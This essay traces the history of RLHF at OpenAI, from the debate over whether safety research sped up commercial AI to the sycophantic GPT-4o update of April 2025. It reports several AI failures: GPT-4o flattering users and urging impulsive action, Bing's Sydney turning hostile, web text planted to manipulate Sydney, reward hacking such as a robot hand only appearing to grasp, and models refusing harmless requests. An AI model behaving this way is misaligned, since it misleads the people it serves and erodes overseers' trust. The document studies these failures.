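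That team also ran the training, using a base model from OpenAI's pretraining researchers. It is harder to tell who was responsible for the feedback. The new conversations came from the chat project, and the older data came from the alignment team. Leike told Heaven that "we" had done the labeling, but OpenAI did not say in the launch post who wrote the instructions or supervised the trainers. Customers' prompts had reached the project through the InstructGPT dataset, and after the launch, OpenAI could also learn directly from the public.

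Executives decided on the release, and no account describes the alignment team as having a veto. The team may not have wanted one. Leike told Heaven that a system's real safety problems were hard to foresee before people used it, and that OpenAI wanted to release each improved model and see how it did.

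## Did the safety researchers' work speed up commercial AI?

Christiano published his defense of RLHF research, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, in January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT came out. Some people who worried about AI risk thought the research had done more harm than good. They wanted more time before anyone built very powerful AI, and OpenAI had just used a method from its own safety team to make the most successful AI product so far. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, raised this objection in the comments, where he and Christiano debated it.

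The safety researchers sped up commercial AI only if RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success, ChatGPT drew more money and people into AI, and nobody else would have had the method ready in time. Habryka and Christiano ended up mostly agreeing about how much money ChatGPT drew in, but they disagreed widely about the rest.

### Why Christiano thought the work was worth doing

Christiano mainly argues that researchers have to build a basic solution before they can usefully study where it fails. Until someone has built RLHF, it is hard to interest people in a problem that RLHF would not fix, especially when existing models misbehave in many simpler ways. He also thought that much of the earlier alignment research mattered only if learning from human judgments required an impractical number of them, so it was worth finding out whether it did.

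Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, made a similar point in 2026. He was replying to *What just happened?* (2026), a critical history of alignment research by Richard Ngo, who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI. Marks argued that if a researcher skips RLHF and goes straight to debate, and debate seems to work, the researcher can't tell whether the debating helped or the human labels alone produced the result without a simpler method to compare it with.

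Christiano did not think the work had sped up AI much. He wrote in his post that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because imitation worked nearly as well. He added that others would have adopted the method anyway as it became more valuable. He also thought it unwise to slow AI down by keeping it bad at doing what people want. He compared this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters reject new taxes.

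Christiano also argued that delay could backfire. If nobody used RLHF, people would underestimate language models for longer, then rush to catch up when they realized their mistake. This is known as an overhang argument, and it has held up less well than the rest of his case. Ngo objects that safety researchers used such arguments to justify speeding up whichever part of AI they worked on, always assuming that some other bottleneck would still limit progress. Marks, who found most of Christiano's case solid in retrospect, called the overhang arguments "bad or half-baked". Another commenter defended them, saying that they concern how fast AI progresses once it becomes dangerous, rather than when it becomes dangerous. On this view, if AI reaches that level sooner, less computing power will be available and progress from there will be slower.

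### What Habryka objected to

Habryka wrote that RLHF was "approximately the only difference" between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He had been arguing for two years that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling language models. He recalled Christiano answering that if this were true, researchers focused on capabilities would already be working on it.

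Habryka overstated the first point, since OpenAI built ChatGPT on GPT-3.5, a considerably stronger base model than GPT-3. He also wrote that a year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, when it was nearly two and a half years. This mistake weakens his argument less, because other laboratories had even longer to build the same thing.

Christiano explained ChatGPT's success differently. He said OpenAI had trained it to talk directly with ordinary users and made it easy to try, and that it astonished people because most had not noticed how good language models already were. He thought they would have noticed soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out, and that a model trained to imitate good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

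If Christiano is right, most of the responsibility lies with the people who designed and released the product. He thought one could reasonably call the launch "a really destructive decision by OpenAI", but he didn't think it was a consequence of RLHF.

### Ten billion dollars and how many weeks

Habryka guessed that ChatGPT led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano thought this was far too high, and asked how much AI investment there was in total and how much it could plausibly vary.

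Habryka estimated total investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, most of it spent inside large companies. He guessed that investment varies by about 50 percent from year to year, and that half of this variation depends on which products take off. By these estimates, the variation due to products is $50 billion to $125 billion. His $10 billion figure is 8 to 20 percent of that, a share he thought was reasonable for the biggest AI product in years.

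$10 billion is only 2 to 5 percent of total investment. Christiano said he was probably happy to agree with that, as he had not realized how broadly Habryka was defining AI investment. He also withdrew part of his earlier objection that if every important event in AI got as much credit as Habryka gave ChatGPT, the effects would add up to far more than the variation that actually occurs. Independent effects partly cancel out, so a hundred of them, each moving investment up or down by $10 billion, would typically move the total by about $100 billion rather than $1 trillion.

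Another commenter thought Habryka's total was inflated. A company that spent $50 billion in a year could hire about 55,000 people, assuming $300,000 in salary and $600,000 in equipment per person, and the largest technology companies employed only 100,000 to 200,000 people each. This commenter guessed $50 billion for all the major companies together. If the total were smaller, $10 billion would be a larger share of it, but it would also be harder to believe that one product caused such a large share.

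Christiano and Habryka then converted the money into time:

| Estimate | Whose | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | Habryka | Extra AI investment because of ChatGPT |
| $200–500 billion | Habryka | All AI investment in 2023 |
| 2–5 percent | Division of the two figures above | ChatGPT's share of all AI investment |
| 1–4 weeks | Christiano | How much sooner powerful AI arrives because of ChatGPT's release |
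| 8–16 weeks | Habryka | The same |
| A few days | Christiano | How much sooner powerful AI arrives because of his own work in 2017–2020 |

All the figures in the table are guesses, except the percentages, which are calculated from guesses. Habryka's estimate in weeks is higher mainly because he thought this money would go more directly toward powerful AI than most AI investment, and so count for three to five times as much. He said he was hugely uncertain about that multiplier. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made an enormous difference to the race, and he worried about Microsoft and Google joining it because he thought them less careful than the existing leaders.

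Both estimates in weeks are for ChatGPT as a whole, not RLHF alone. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would make its share at least 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano thought imitation would have done nearly as well, which implies a figure for RLHF close to zero. Neither lowered his figure to account for the chance that someone else would have supplied the method in time.

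Christiano estimated his own effect in a footnote added to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* long after he published it. He would "wildly guess" that his work on RLHF and early language models put him among the top 100 people accelerating AI, but not the top 10, and that he sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over four years, or a few days. He added that losing a week in 2018 did little harm, because few people were then working to make AI safer.

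### Was RLHF much better than imitation?

The most direct evidence is OpenAI's switch to PPO for text-davinci-003, which Christiano thought made only a modest difference. PPO may not account for all of that difference, since OpenAI could have changed other parts of the training at the same time.

Ngo thinks Christiano's claim about imitation is very suspect, and cites the finding that labelers preferred a small InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. He says the larger model had supervised fine-tuning, but this looks like a mistake. Ouyang and colleagues compared the small model with ordinary GPT-3, so the result doesn't separate the effect of RLHF from that of imitation. The largest InstructGPT's 73 percent win rate over the supervised model is better evidence for Ngo's view, though extra data may explain part of it.

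The public got a free chat window and a model trained with PPO at almost the same time, so ChatGPT's popularity doesn't show which mattered more. Some commenters argued that the interface must explain its success, since people could already use similar models through the API and had shown little interest. But text-davinci-003 had been available there for only a few days when ChatGPT launched. The GPT-3.5 model that the public had ignored for months was text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained by imitation rather than with PPO.

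Average quality may also be the wrong thing to measure. One commenter guessed that RLHF improves a model's good answers only modestly but does more to reduce how often it gives terrible ones. A large company deciding whether to release a chatbot probably cares more about the terrible answers.

### Microsoft's Bing chatbot

In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot for its search engine Bing, using a model from OpenAI. Users soon found that the chatbot, also known by its internal name, Sydney, could turn hostile. It told one user, who had posted its confidential rules on Twitter, that those rules were more important than not harming him, in a case collected by Zvi in *AI #1*.

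Habryka thought Bing might settle the argument. In a comment on the forum post *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern had suggested that Bing's chatbot, Sydney, was a version of GPT-4 that Microsoft had hurriedly fine-tuned on sample dialogues, without RLHF. Willison publicized the theory at the time, including Gwern's suggestion that OpenAI had not wanted to share its valuable feedback data. If Gwern was right, Microsoft had tried the next best method after RLHF and got a product that Habryka considered "economically unviable".

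Other people explained Bing's behavior differently. Evan Hubinger, who wrote the original Bing post, was surprised at how bad the fine-tuning seemed to be, but raised the possibility that such behavior is harder to remove from larger models. An essay in Communications of the ACM suggested that Microsoft might have put an RLHF model it already had on top of a newer base model, and that this "just didn't work". It also discussed whether Microsoft had switched off a filter on purpose to see what would go wrong. If any of these explanations is right, Bing would be weak evidence about what happens without RLHF.

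Gwern later added a note that the theory "has now been confirmed". Ngo also treats it as settled that Sydney had no RLHF. They may well be right, but Bing would still be a poor test of imitation done well. Sydney repeated itself a lot, and a commenter pointed out that text-davinci-002 and an early version of Google's LaMDA did not, although they were also trained without RLHF. Sydney could also search the web, where some users planted text to manipulate it.

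Habryka accepted that poor data might be to blame, but doubted it. He offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with more supervised training and no RLHF, its failures would still be much worse than ChatGPT's. Bing's failures are some evidence for his view that RLHF made chatbots safer to sell, but they cannot show that a careful company would have needed RLHF.

### Would someone else have built it?

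Christiano thought that Schulman's team would have reached RLHF, or something equally good, without the safety researchers. He reasoned that Schulman specialized in reinforcement learning, would have turned to language models after GPT-3 anyway, and had tastes in research similar to his own.

Habryka was unimpressed by this example because Schulman cared about safety himself. He guessed that Schulman would have dropped RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it was removing a commercial bottleneck. Christiano doubted this, since he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, partly supports Habryka. He remembers Schulman presenting WebGPT as an alignment project, arguing that a model that can look things up will be more honest.

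Schulman has said that he took up the safety team's method. We can't tell from this what he would have done without it. But he already had PPO, and researchers outside OpenAI were also training models on human feedback, so someone would probably have combined the two within a few years.

But the history of who built RLHF chatbots supports Habryka. He wrote that Anthropic was the only other laboratory with its own RLHF system, and he didn't count it because so many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He overlooked Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind trained with RLHF in 2022, but Geoffrey Irving led that project after leaving OpenAI's safety team. Ngo therefore argues that when safety researchers said someone else would do the work anyway, that person was usually another safety researcher making the same argument.

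Ngo also quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who had expected Sparrow to fail because "just using RL seemed too easy". If Hassabis doubted the method would work, it was probably less obvious then than it looks now. Christiano could still reply that other researchers had less reason to try it while safety teams were already doing so.

Christiano held that the safety researchers did RLHF before it was commercially important, and that others would have done it once it was. If so, the work did little harm, because the method would have been ready by the time companies needed it. The same reasoning limits the benefit to letting researchers start on harder problems sooner. Christiano conceded that most of the follow-up work did not go well at the scale of GPT-3. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working on models the size of Curie, the second largest on OpenAI's API,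 and said he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. He called this the most compelling argument against the value of the work, because the researchers could have waited for someone else to build RLHF and spent the time on approaches that suited smaller models.

### Does RLHF hide problems?

A separate objection is that RLHF makes AI look safer than it is. It trains a model to avoid behavior that looks bad to a labeler, but some bad behavior looks fine. In an early case, OpenAI's simulated robot hand only appeared to be holding an object. If the visible faults disappear, people may stop looking for the hidden ones.

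Christiano replied that RLHF makes these failures easier to study. Researchers can train a model on the judgments of a weak overseer and then have a stronger one check whether the model learned to mislead the first. They can still train models without RLHF. As for the false sense of security, he thought people who ran into an embarrassing fault would patch it with RLHF later or use some cruder trick now. He saw little reason to expect that leaving superficial problems alone would push companies to find deep solutions.

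This seems right about companies, but a commenter under *What just happened?* raised a version of the objection that is harder to answer. The commenter argued that companies will eventually fix any problem that obviously hurts their products, so safety researchers gain little by fixing it sooner. Problems that nobody can yet see clearly need years of thought, and faster commercial progress leaves fewer years for them. The commenter concluded that commercially useful safety work is probably worse than useless unless someone gives a specific argument for it. Marks answers that current models could cause a great deal of havoc but mostly don't, so he thinks critics should not assume that the work had no benefits.

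### Training the language models

Christiano thought his critics were criticizing the wrong thing. He wrote that "the big argument for negative impact" came from safety-motivated people being involved in training language models at all.

A good deal of evidence suggests that the safety researchers' work sped up commercial AI. According to Ngo, Amodei pushed OpenAI to scale up from GPT-1 to GPT-2 and then GPT-3, largely on the grounds that it would help alignment research. The journalist Karen Hao reports that Amodei told her in 2019 that OpenAI wanted a language model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. Irving told the author Sebastian Mallaby that the team had struggled to get models to follow instructions, and then decided to "just make the language models stronger". Irving then helped start DeepMind's first large language model, Gopher, in 2020. Christiano,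 however, told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2.

These accounts make it harder to separate RLHF from the rest, as Christiano would like to do. If the safety team wanted bigger models partly so that people could give them feedback, the plan to use RLHF was one reason to build them. It was not the only reason, since Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever had started the GPT series. Ngo himself does not think that only OpenAI could have produced large language models.

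Christiano also warned other safety researchers against treating "RLHF progress" as "alignment progress". He did not think improving RLHF was automatically good, and wanted researchers to explain which important failure their work would address. He was most interested in failures too rare or too dangerous to train on directly, and in questions whose answers people cannot check. Work on reducing the number of human comparisons in RLHF shows why this warning is needed. In 2017 this was a safety aim, because alignment researchers doubted that the approach was affordable. Once companies were using RLHF in their products, the same improvement would mostly have saved them money.

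Ngo goes further, saying that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning. He thinks Christiano's retrospective was more a defense of his past decisions than a neutral assessment, and points out that the original version did not mention ChatGPT. But he admits he cannot show that the harm outweighed the benefits, because that depends on what would have happened otherwise. During the discussion, a commenter pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, had praised OpenAI's summarization paper when it came out. Yudkowsky liked that the researchers had expected training against the reward model to break down and had measured when it did. Ngo said this moved him somewhat toward thinking the work had been "a reasonable bet at the time" that only looks bad in hindsight.

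## Post-training after ChatGPT and the sycophantic GPT-4o update of 2025

In 2022, different teams supplied models to the API's customers and ChatGPT's users. After ChatGPT's launch, a single post-training team supplied both. Schulman co-led that team from 2022 to 2024. According to his biography at Stanford HAI, an AI research institute, the team "developed models for ChatGPT and the OpenAI API".

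The term "post-training" was new to most people outside OpenAI. Lambert's slides for a talk at Cornell, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026), trace the term to OpenAI and its first prominent public use to the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI then credited a "post-training alignment process" with making GPT-4 more factual. The phrase used "alignment", previously the name of a team and a research field, for a stage in making a product.

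To check the result, OpenAI had labelers compare GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's answers to 5,214 prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT or the API. Much like InstructGPT's labelers, they judged whether an answer was what the user would have wanted, and they preferred GPT-4's answers 70.2 percent of the time. OpenAI had first removed prompts with sensitive content, so the figure covers only ordinary requests. Some of the improvement must also have come from the better base model.

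Other tests compared GPT-4 before and after post-training. On TruthfulQA, the test of common falsehoods, the base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and most of the improvement came with RLHF. But post-training also left the model much less well calibrated. When the base model gave an exam answer a 70 percent chance of being right, it had been right about 70 percent of the time.

### Who did what on GPT-4

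The GPT-4 report credits 23 core contributors under the heading "Reinforcement Learning & Alignment". Comparing the main leads with the lists for InstructGPT and ChatGPT shows where each came from:

| Responsibility for GPT-4 | Lead | Primary author of the InstructGPT paper | Among the first twelve names on the ChatGPT list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | John Schulman | No | Yes |
| Training | Barret Zoph | No | Yes |
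| Reward model | Shengjia Zhao | No | Yes |
| "Data flywheel" | Liam Fedus | No | Yes |
| Instruction-following data | Long Ouyang (collection), Carroll Wainwright (infrastructure) | Yes | No |
| Alignment | Jan Leike, Ryan Lowe | Yes | No |
| Refusals and model safety | Johannes Heidecke, Chong Zhang | No | No |

Members of the group that led ChatGPT were in charge of the training and the reward model. The InstructGPT researchers kept the instruction data and the alignment title. The report doesn't define Fedus's role, but a "data flywheel" usually means using data from a product to improve it, which attracts more users and more data.

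Collecting human feedback had also become a job for specialists. The credits list two product managers and an operations manager for human data, whereas in 2020 the researchers themselves had trained the labelers and answered their questions.

Twelve people appear under "flagship training runs". Neither alignment co-lead is among them, but neither is Schulman, so the list probably reflects who did the daily work more than who was in charge. It does include Heidecke and Zhang, the two people responsible for refusals. The model-safety list has 26 names, including Schulman, Zoph, Leike and Lowe. Safety work on GPT-4 was spread across post-training rather than left to a separate group that inspected the model at the end.

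A separate deployment section of the credits lists Sandhini Agarwal as launch safety lead and Joanne Jang as one of two product co-leads. Jang later founded the team that shaped ChatGPT's personality.

The categories changed over the next eighteen months. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) technical work and authors* (2023), the credits for the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, groups alignment with preparing a model for users and lists safety separately. Eighteen people, including Zoph, Fedus, Lowe and Ouyang, are credited under "deployment, alignment, & post-training research". The safety section covers policy research, red teaming (attempts to make the model misbehave) and "safety systems research".

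In September 2024, OpenAI divided the credits for o1, its first reasoning model, into "Reasoning Research" and "Reasoning Technical Safety", and the word "alignment" no longer appeared in the headings. Four of the eight safety leads were also listed among the reasoning researchers, so the work was less divided than the headings suggest.

### Who led the team

Schulman had been moving back toward safety before he left OpenAI for Anthropic in August 2024. According to NBC DFW, OpenAI called him its head of alignment science in June and put him on a safety committee that advised the board. This was shortly after the company disbanded Superalignment, its team for controlling systems smarter than people.

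Zoph, by then head of post-training, left in September along with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Bob McGrew, the chief research officer. Fedus took over post-training. McKay reports in *Liam Fedus to Lead Post-Training at OpenAI as Luke Metz Departs* that Fedus was promoted as Metz, another senior member of the ChatGPT group, announced he was leaving, but doesn't say that one caused the other.

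These changes made news because the post was important. The o1 credits list Zoph as one of eight people in "executive leadership", alongside Altman, Brockman and Murati. Fedus was one of seven leaders of the research on o1 and had previously worked on ChatGPT. Neither he nor Zoph had written any of the safety team's RLHF papers.

Fedus left in March 2025 to start a company. By August, Max Schwarzer, whom the o1 credits list as a foundational contributor, was leading post-training. He was a vice president of research when he left for Anthropic in March 2026, and he wrote that he wanted "to get back into the weeds in RL research", according to exchange4media's *OpenAI’s VP of Research Max Schwarzer joins Anthropic* (2026).

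It is unclear who, if anyone, then took charge of all post-training. The MAD Podcast's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois* (May 2026) introduced Dubois as co-lead of Post-training Frontiers, a team that had led post-training for OpenAI's reasoning models, including GPT-5.5. OpenAI's job advertisements from the same year describe other teams, including one that trains agents for ChatGPT, the API and Codex, its coding product (*Agent Post-Training, Personality*). Post-training seems to have become the work of several teams, and Dubois is the most recent publicly named leader of any of them.

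Zoph's brief return helps show how OpenAI separated research from product. He came back in January 2026 to work for Fidji Simo, who ran the applications business. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, considered it significant that he would not report to Mark Chen, the head of research. He left again after five months, and Field (2026), in *Barret Zoph is out at OpenAI again after just five months*, describes him as the head of enterprise AI sales. Post-training stayed under Chen, so the team that made ChatGPT's models was formally a research team, although its output was a product.

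### Rewards based on written rules

People responsible for safety could still influence a training run that someone else led, for example by supplying part of the reward.

GPT-4 needed this because, after RLHF alone, the model might still comply with dangerous requests or refuse harmless ones. When asked where to find cheap cigarettes, an early version replied that it could not help people obtain "illegal or harmful products". The released version said it could not endorse smoking, then suggested tobacco stores and duty-free shops.

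OpenAI's remedy was to have GPT-4 grade answers against human-written rubrics during training. GPT-4 sorts each answer into a category, such as a refusal in the right style, a refusal in the wrong style (evasive or rambling, for instance), disallowed content, or a safe answer that does not refuse. The model being trained earns extra reward for properly refusing harmful requests and for answering prompts known to be safe.

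Tong Mu, Alec Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI described a later version in 2024, in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. They broke the rubrics into short statements that are either true or false of an answer, for example that it contains an apology or passes judgment on the user. The grader estimates how likely each statement is to be true, and the total reward is

$$R_{\text{total}}(x,y) = r(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

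where *r* is the ordinary reward model's score, φᵢ is the grader's estimate for statement *i*, and *w*ᵢ is the weight on that statement. The researchers fitted the weights to a small set of example answers, so that the total reward ranked them in the order that the rules required.

Suppose a user asks how to make a dangerous chemical, and the reward model scores a detailed recipe 1.5, a scolding refusal 0.6 and a polite refusal 0.5. Training on these scores alone would favor the recipe. If the rules subtract 2 for disallowed content, subtract 0.5 for passing judgment and add 0.5 for refusing, the recipe drops to −0.5, the scolding refusal stays at 0.6 and the polite refusal rises to 1.0.

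The reward model still scores everything the rules do not cover. If the policy changes, the safety staff can edit a few statements instead of paying labelers to redo thousands of comparisons.

Mu and colleagues gave models a single score out of 100 that combined how often they avoided unsafe answers and how often they avoided refusing harmless requests. A model trained with rule-based rewards scored 97.1. One trained on human safety feedback scored 91.7, losing points mainly because it refused too many harmless requests.

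The figures for GPT-4 are harder to interpret because OpenAI did not say how much of the improvement came from the rules and how much from the model's better base model and additional safety data. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 produced disallowed content 82 percent less often than GPT-3.5 and followed company policy on sensitive requests, such as those about medical advice or self-harm, 29 percent more often. On a standard test, it wrote toxic text 0.73 percent of the time, compared with 6.48 percent for GPT-3.5.

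Schulman co-authored the 2024 paper while co-leading post-training, so safety staff were hardly forcing the method on an unwilling team. But their influence had limits, because a rule affects only behavior that someone thought to cover, and even a good rule does little if its weight is small compared with the rest of the reward.

### Training a model to reason about the rules

With rule-based rewards, the grader is given the rules, but the model in training has to infer them from its scores. Melody Guan, Manas Joglekar, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried teaching the rules directly in *Deliberative Alignment*, published in December 2024. They used the method on the o1 models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer.

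The researchers began with a reasoning model that had no safety training and gave it prompts along with the relevant parts of OpenAI's safety policy. The model reasoned about how the policy applied, then answered. Another model, which could also read the policy, graded the results and kept the good ones. The researchers then removed the policy text from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the remaining prompts, reasoning and answers, so it learned to recall the policy and reason about it without being shown the text.

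The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning, again using a grader that could read the policy. This time they hid the model's chain of reasoning from the grader, because rewarding the reasoning might have taught the model to write reasoning that looked good while it did something else. People wrote the policy, but they did not have to write or compare any answers.

The trained o1 models were harder to trick into helping with harmful requests than GPT-4o, and they also refused fewer harmless ones. Safety methods more often improve one of these while worsening the other. The o1 models differ from GPT-4o in many ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method. But Guan and colleagues also trained versions with only the fine-tuning or only the reinforcement learning, and these performed between a model with no safety training and one trained with the full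 method.

The o1 credits list Guan, Joglekar and Wallace as both reasoning researchers and safety staff. Working in both roles may be the practical way to influence a training run that other people lead. GPT-4o did not reason before answering, so a safety method that relied on such reasoning was of no use for the update that went wrong in April 2025.

### The Model Spec

Both methods require written rules. In May 2024 OpenAI published the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. It covers general aims, firm rules such as not giving out dangerous information, and default behavior that customers can change. Under the Model Spec, OpenAI's instructions override those of the developer who builds on the model, and the developer's instructions override the user's.

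OpenAI planned to give the Model Spec to researchers and labelers as guidance for RLHF, and to explore whether models could learn from it directly. The document is thus a public successor to the instructions that Ouyang and colleagues wrote for their labelers, which put helpfulness first in training and truthfulness first in testing. Because the Model Spec is public, outsiders can more easily see and criticize choices like this.

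OpenAI published the Model Spec under the company's name. Joanne Jang, the former GPT-4 product co-lead, spoke to reporters as someone who had worked on it. Schulman's biography lists written specifications of this kind among his research interests, with the Model Spec as an example, but does not say what part he had in it. The document does not belong solely to the product side or the safety side. It states aims, so it leaves open how heavily a training run should weigh them.

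### A weekend in April

In April 2025, ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, and most people got GPT-4o when they opened it. OpenAI began rolling out an update to the model on April 24 and finished the next day. The company expected users to find the change subtle and did not announce it in advance.

The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

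OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post that came out within days, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" while trying to improve the model's personality. A longer post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on May 2. Willison (2025), in a post with the same title, recalled calling the first explanation "relatively thin". He was much happier with the second, which he compared to a good engineering report on an outage.

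### How the reward changed

By 2025 OpenAI combined several reward signals instead of relying on one model trained on labelers' comparisons. OpenAI says these signals are meant to assess, among other things, whether a response is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like it. Its developers decide how much each signal counts.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable to try, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes reward agreement, and OpenAI concluded that the update had weakened the "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI did not say what the primary signal was.

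Besides using feedback from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, the update changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier chats. OpenAI had tested many of these changes separately, and each had looked like an improvement. Its early assessment was that together they might have caused the sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how that can happen. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan, and the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.6 points higher than a flattering one. The thumbs signal shifts the difference toward the flattering answer by 0.4 points, and another change by 0.3. With either change alone, the candid answer still scores higher, by 0.2 or 0.3 points, but with both, the flattering answer scores higher by 0.1.

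Training amplifies small differences like these. If the KL penalty's β is 0.1 and the starting model is equally likely to give either answer, the best possible model before the update would give the candid answer about 400 times as often as the flattering one. After the update, it would give the flattering answer nearly 3 times as often as the candid one. A team that tested the two changes separately would have approved both.

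OpenAI could tell the labelers who compared answers to put truthfulness first, train them, and drop those who ignored the instructions. It had no such control over users giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, who chose when to rate and were usually judging an answer about their own lives. By giving users' ratings more influence, the company gave up some of the control over feedback that its safety researchers had worked hard to get in 2020.

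### Why the checks did not stop it

OpenAI's automated tests of the update, including those of behavior, mostly looked good, but none measured sycophancy. Although staff were researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, that research was not yet part of the pre-launch checks.

OpenAI also had safety tests that could block a release. They mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and the model's answers in high-stakes situations, such as conversations about suicide. The company measured hallucination and deception too, but more to track progress than to block a launch. A model could therefore pass the tests even if it was too agreeable to well-meaning users.

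OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing it with the old one. Those users seemed to like it, but this was weaker evidence than it looked. The update had just trained the model to earn more thumbs-up, so the model should do well on a test that counted thumbs ratings, choices between answers and patterns of use. Stiennon and colleagues had discovered over-optimization in their summarization work by comparing the reward with a separate measure, and the A/B test was too close to the reward to provide that kind of check.

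The expert testers came closest to catching the problem. OpenAI asks experienced staff to talk to each new model before launch, in sessions it informally calls "vibe checks". Some testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time.

OpenAI therefore had good metrics on one side and a few people's unease on the other, and it chose to launch the update. In May, the company wrote, "Unfortunately, this was the wrong call." It did not say who made the decision, which team they belonged to, or whether anyone in safety objected.

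The testers' vague doubts about the model's manner should have prompted OpenAI to test for sycophancy, because the Model Spec already discouraged it and the company had been discussing the risk. The case for launching had some merit, since the testers could not name the fault and a company that held back every update that felt odd to someone would release very little.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgment and the A/B results looked good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and explain even small updates. It also planned to let volunteers try certain updates before everyone else.

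In the earlier post, OpenAI had proposed changing the feedback to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would help with users who eventually tire of flattery, but not with those who go on enjoying it, and long-term satisfaction is still a measure of what pleases the customer. The promise to let a person's judgment block a launch probably matters more, though it depends on whether the people in charge are willing to block one.

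In an August 2025 memo, Mark Chen told employees that the Model Behavior team, about fourteen researchers responsible for ChatGPT's personality, would join post-training and report to Schwarzer. Ammon News' *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT’s personality* and TechBriefly's *OpenAI merges Model Behavior team into Post Training* (2025) both took the story from TechCrunch, which had seen the memo. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the changes. Jang, who founded the team, left it to start a group that would design new ways of using AI.

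The team joined post-training, and its work was apparently still there in 2026. OpenAI's job advertisement *Research Engineer / Research Scientist* lists a Personality & Model Behavior team under post-training, inside a larger team called Personal AGI. Because of the merger, the people who judge a model's personality now share a manager with the people who train it. They can raise problems earlier, while the reward is still being designed, but they may find it harder to stop a launch that their manager wants.

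### Who owned the reward

OpenAI's goal for the update was a better product. The feedback signal it added came from ChatGPT's users, and it also relied on those users' reactions when it decided to launch. One would expect this when a product's owner also owns the reward. The same idea of success then shapes the training, the test and the decision to launch, so each is less likely to expose a fault in the others.

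The evidence does not establish that the product teams were responsible for the failure. Post-training was part of research, and neither post identifies who added the thumbs signal or chose its weight. The expert testers OpenAI overruled were also checking the model on its behalf, and may well have included product staff.

The episode also cannot show that safety researchers would have done better. They never trained their own version of GPT-4o on the same data, and they had made a similar mistake with their 2019 summarizer, which learned to copy. But they had no product to ship and could spend the next year fixing how they collected feedback. OpenAI found its mistake with GPT-4o in three days because hundreds of millions of people were using the model.

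## What the safety researchers kept

After RLHF moved into production, OpenAI's alignment team kept working on how to train a model on human judgments when people cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. This is harder than a problem like flattery, which most readers can recognize. Researchers call this work scalable oversight. It was what first interested Christiano in RLHF, and the InstructGPT and ChatGPT projects mostly did not address it.

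### Judging what people cannot easily check

The team started with books, because a labeler needs many hours to read a novel before judging a summary of it. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Jeff Wu, Long Ouyang and colleagues had a version of GPT-3 summarize each passage of a book, then summarize groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary was left. Labelers wrote and compared summaries for one step at a time, so they only had to read a passage or a few shorter summaries. This was a simple form of the amplification Christiano had planned, in which the model's earlier summaries helped people judge its later ones.

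To test the result, the researchers had labelers read 40 popular books published in 2020, too recently to be in GPT-3's training data. The labelers gave only about 5 percent of the largest model's summaries a six out of seven, roughly the average score for human-written ones. Many of the summaries read like lists of events. The method does not seem to have gone into a product. Later models could process a whole book at once, so customers had less need for the method, although labelers would still struggle to check the summaries.

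In the next project, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders, Catherine Yeh and colleagues trained models to point out flaws in short summaries by imitating human-written critiques. Labelers who saw the models' critiques found about 50 percent more flaws than labelers working alone. The critiques also helped labelers find flaws in summaries that people had deliberately made misleading. However, the models often recognized a bad answer but could not explain what was wrong with it, so a labeler who relied on their critiques would still miss some problems.

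Collin Burns, Pavel Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* what happens when the supervisor is less capable than the model it trains. They could not test this with people and a superhuman model, so they used a small model in place of the people. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. Then they fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels and measured how far it rose above its supervisor:

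$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{strong model on weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model on correct labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

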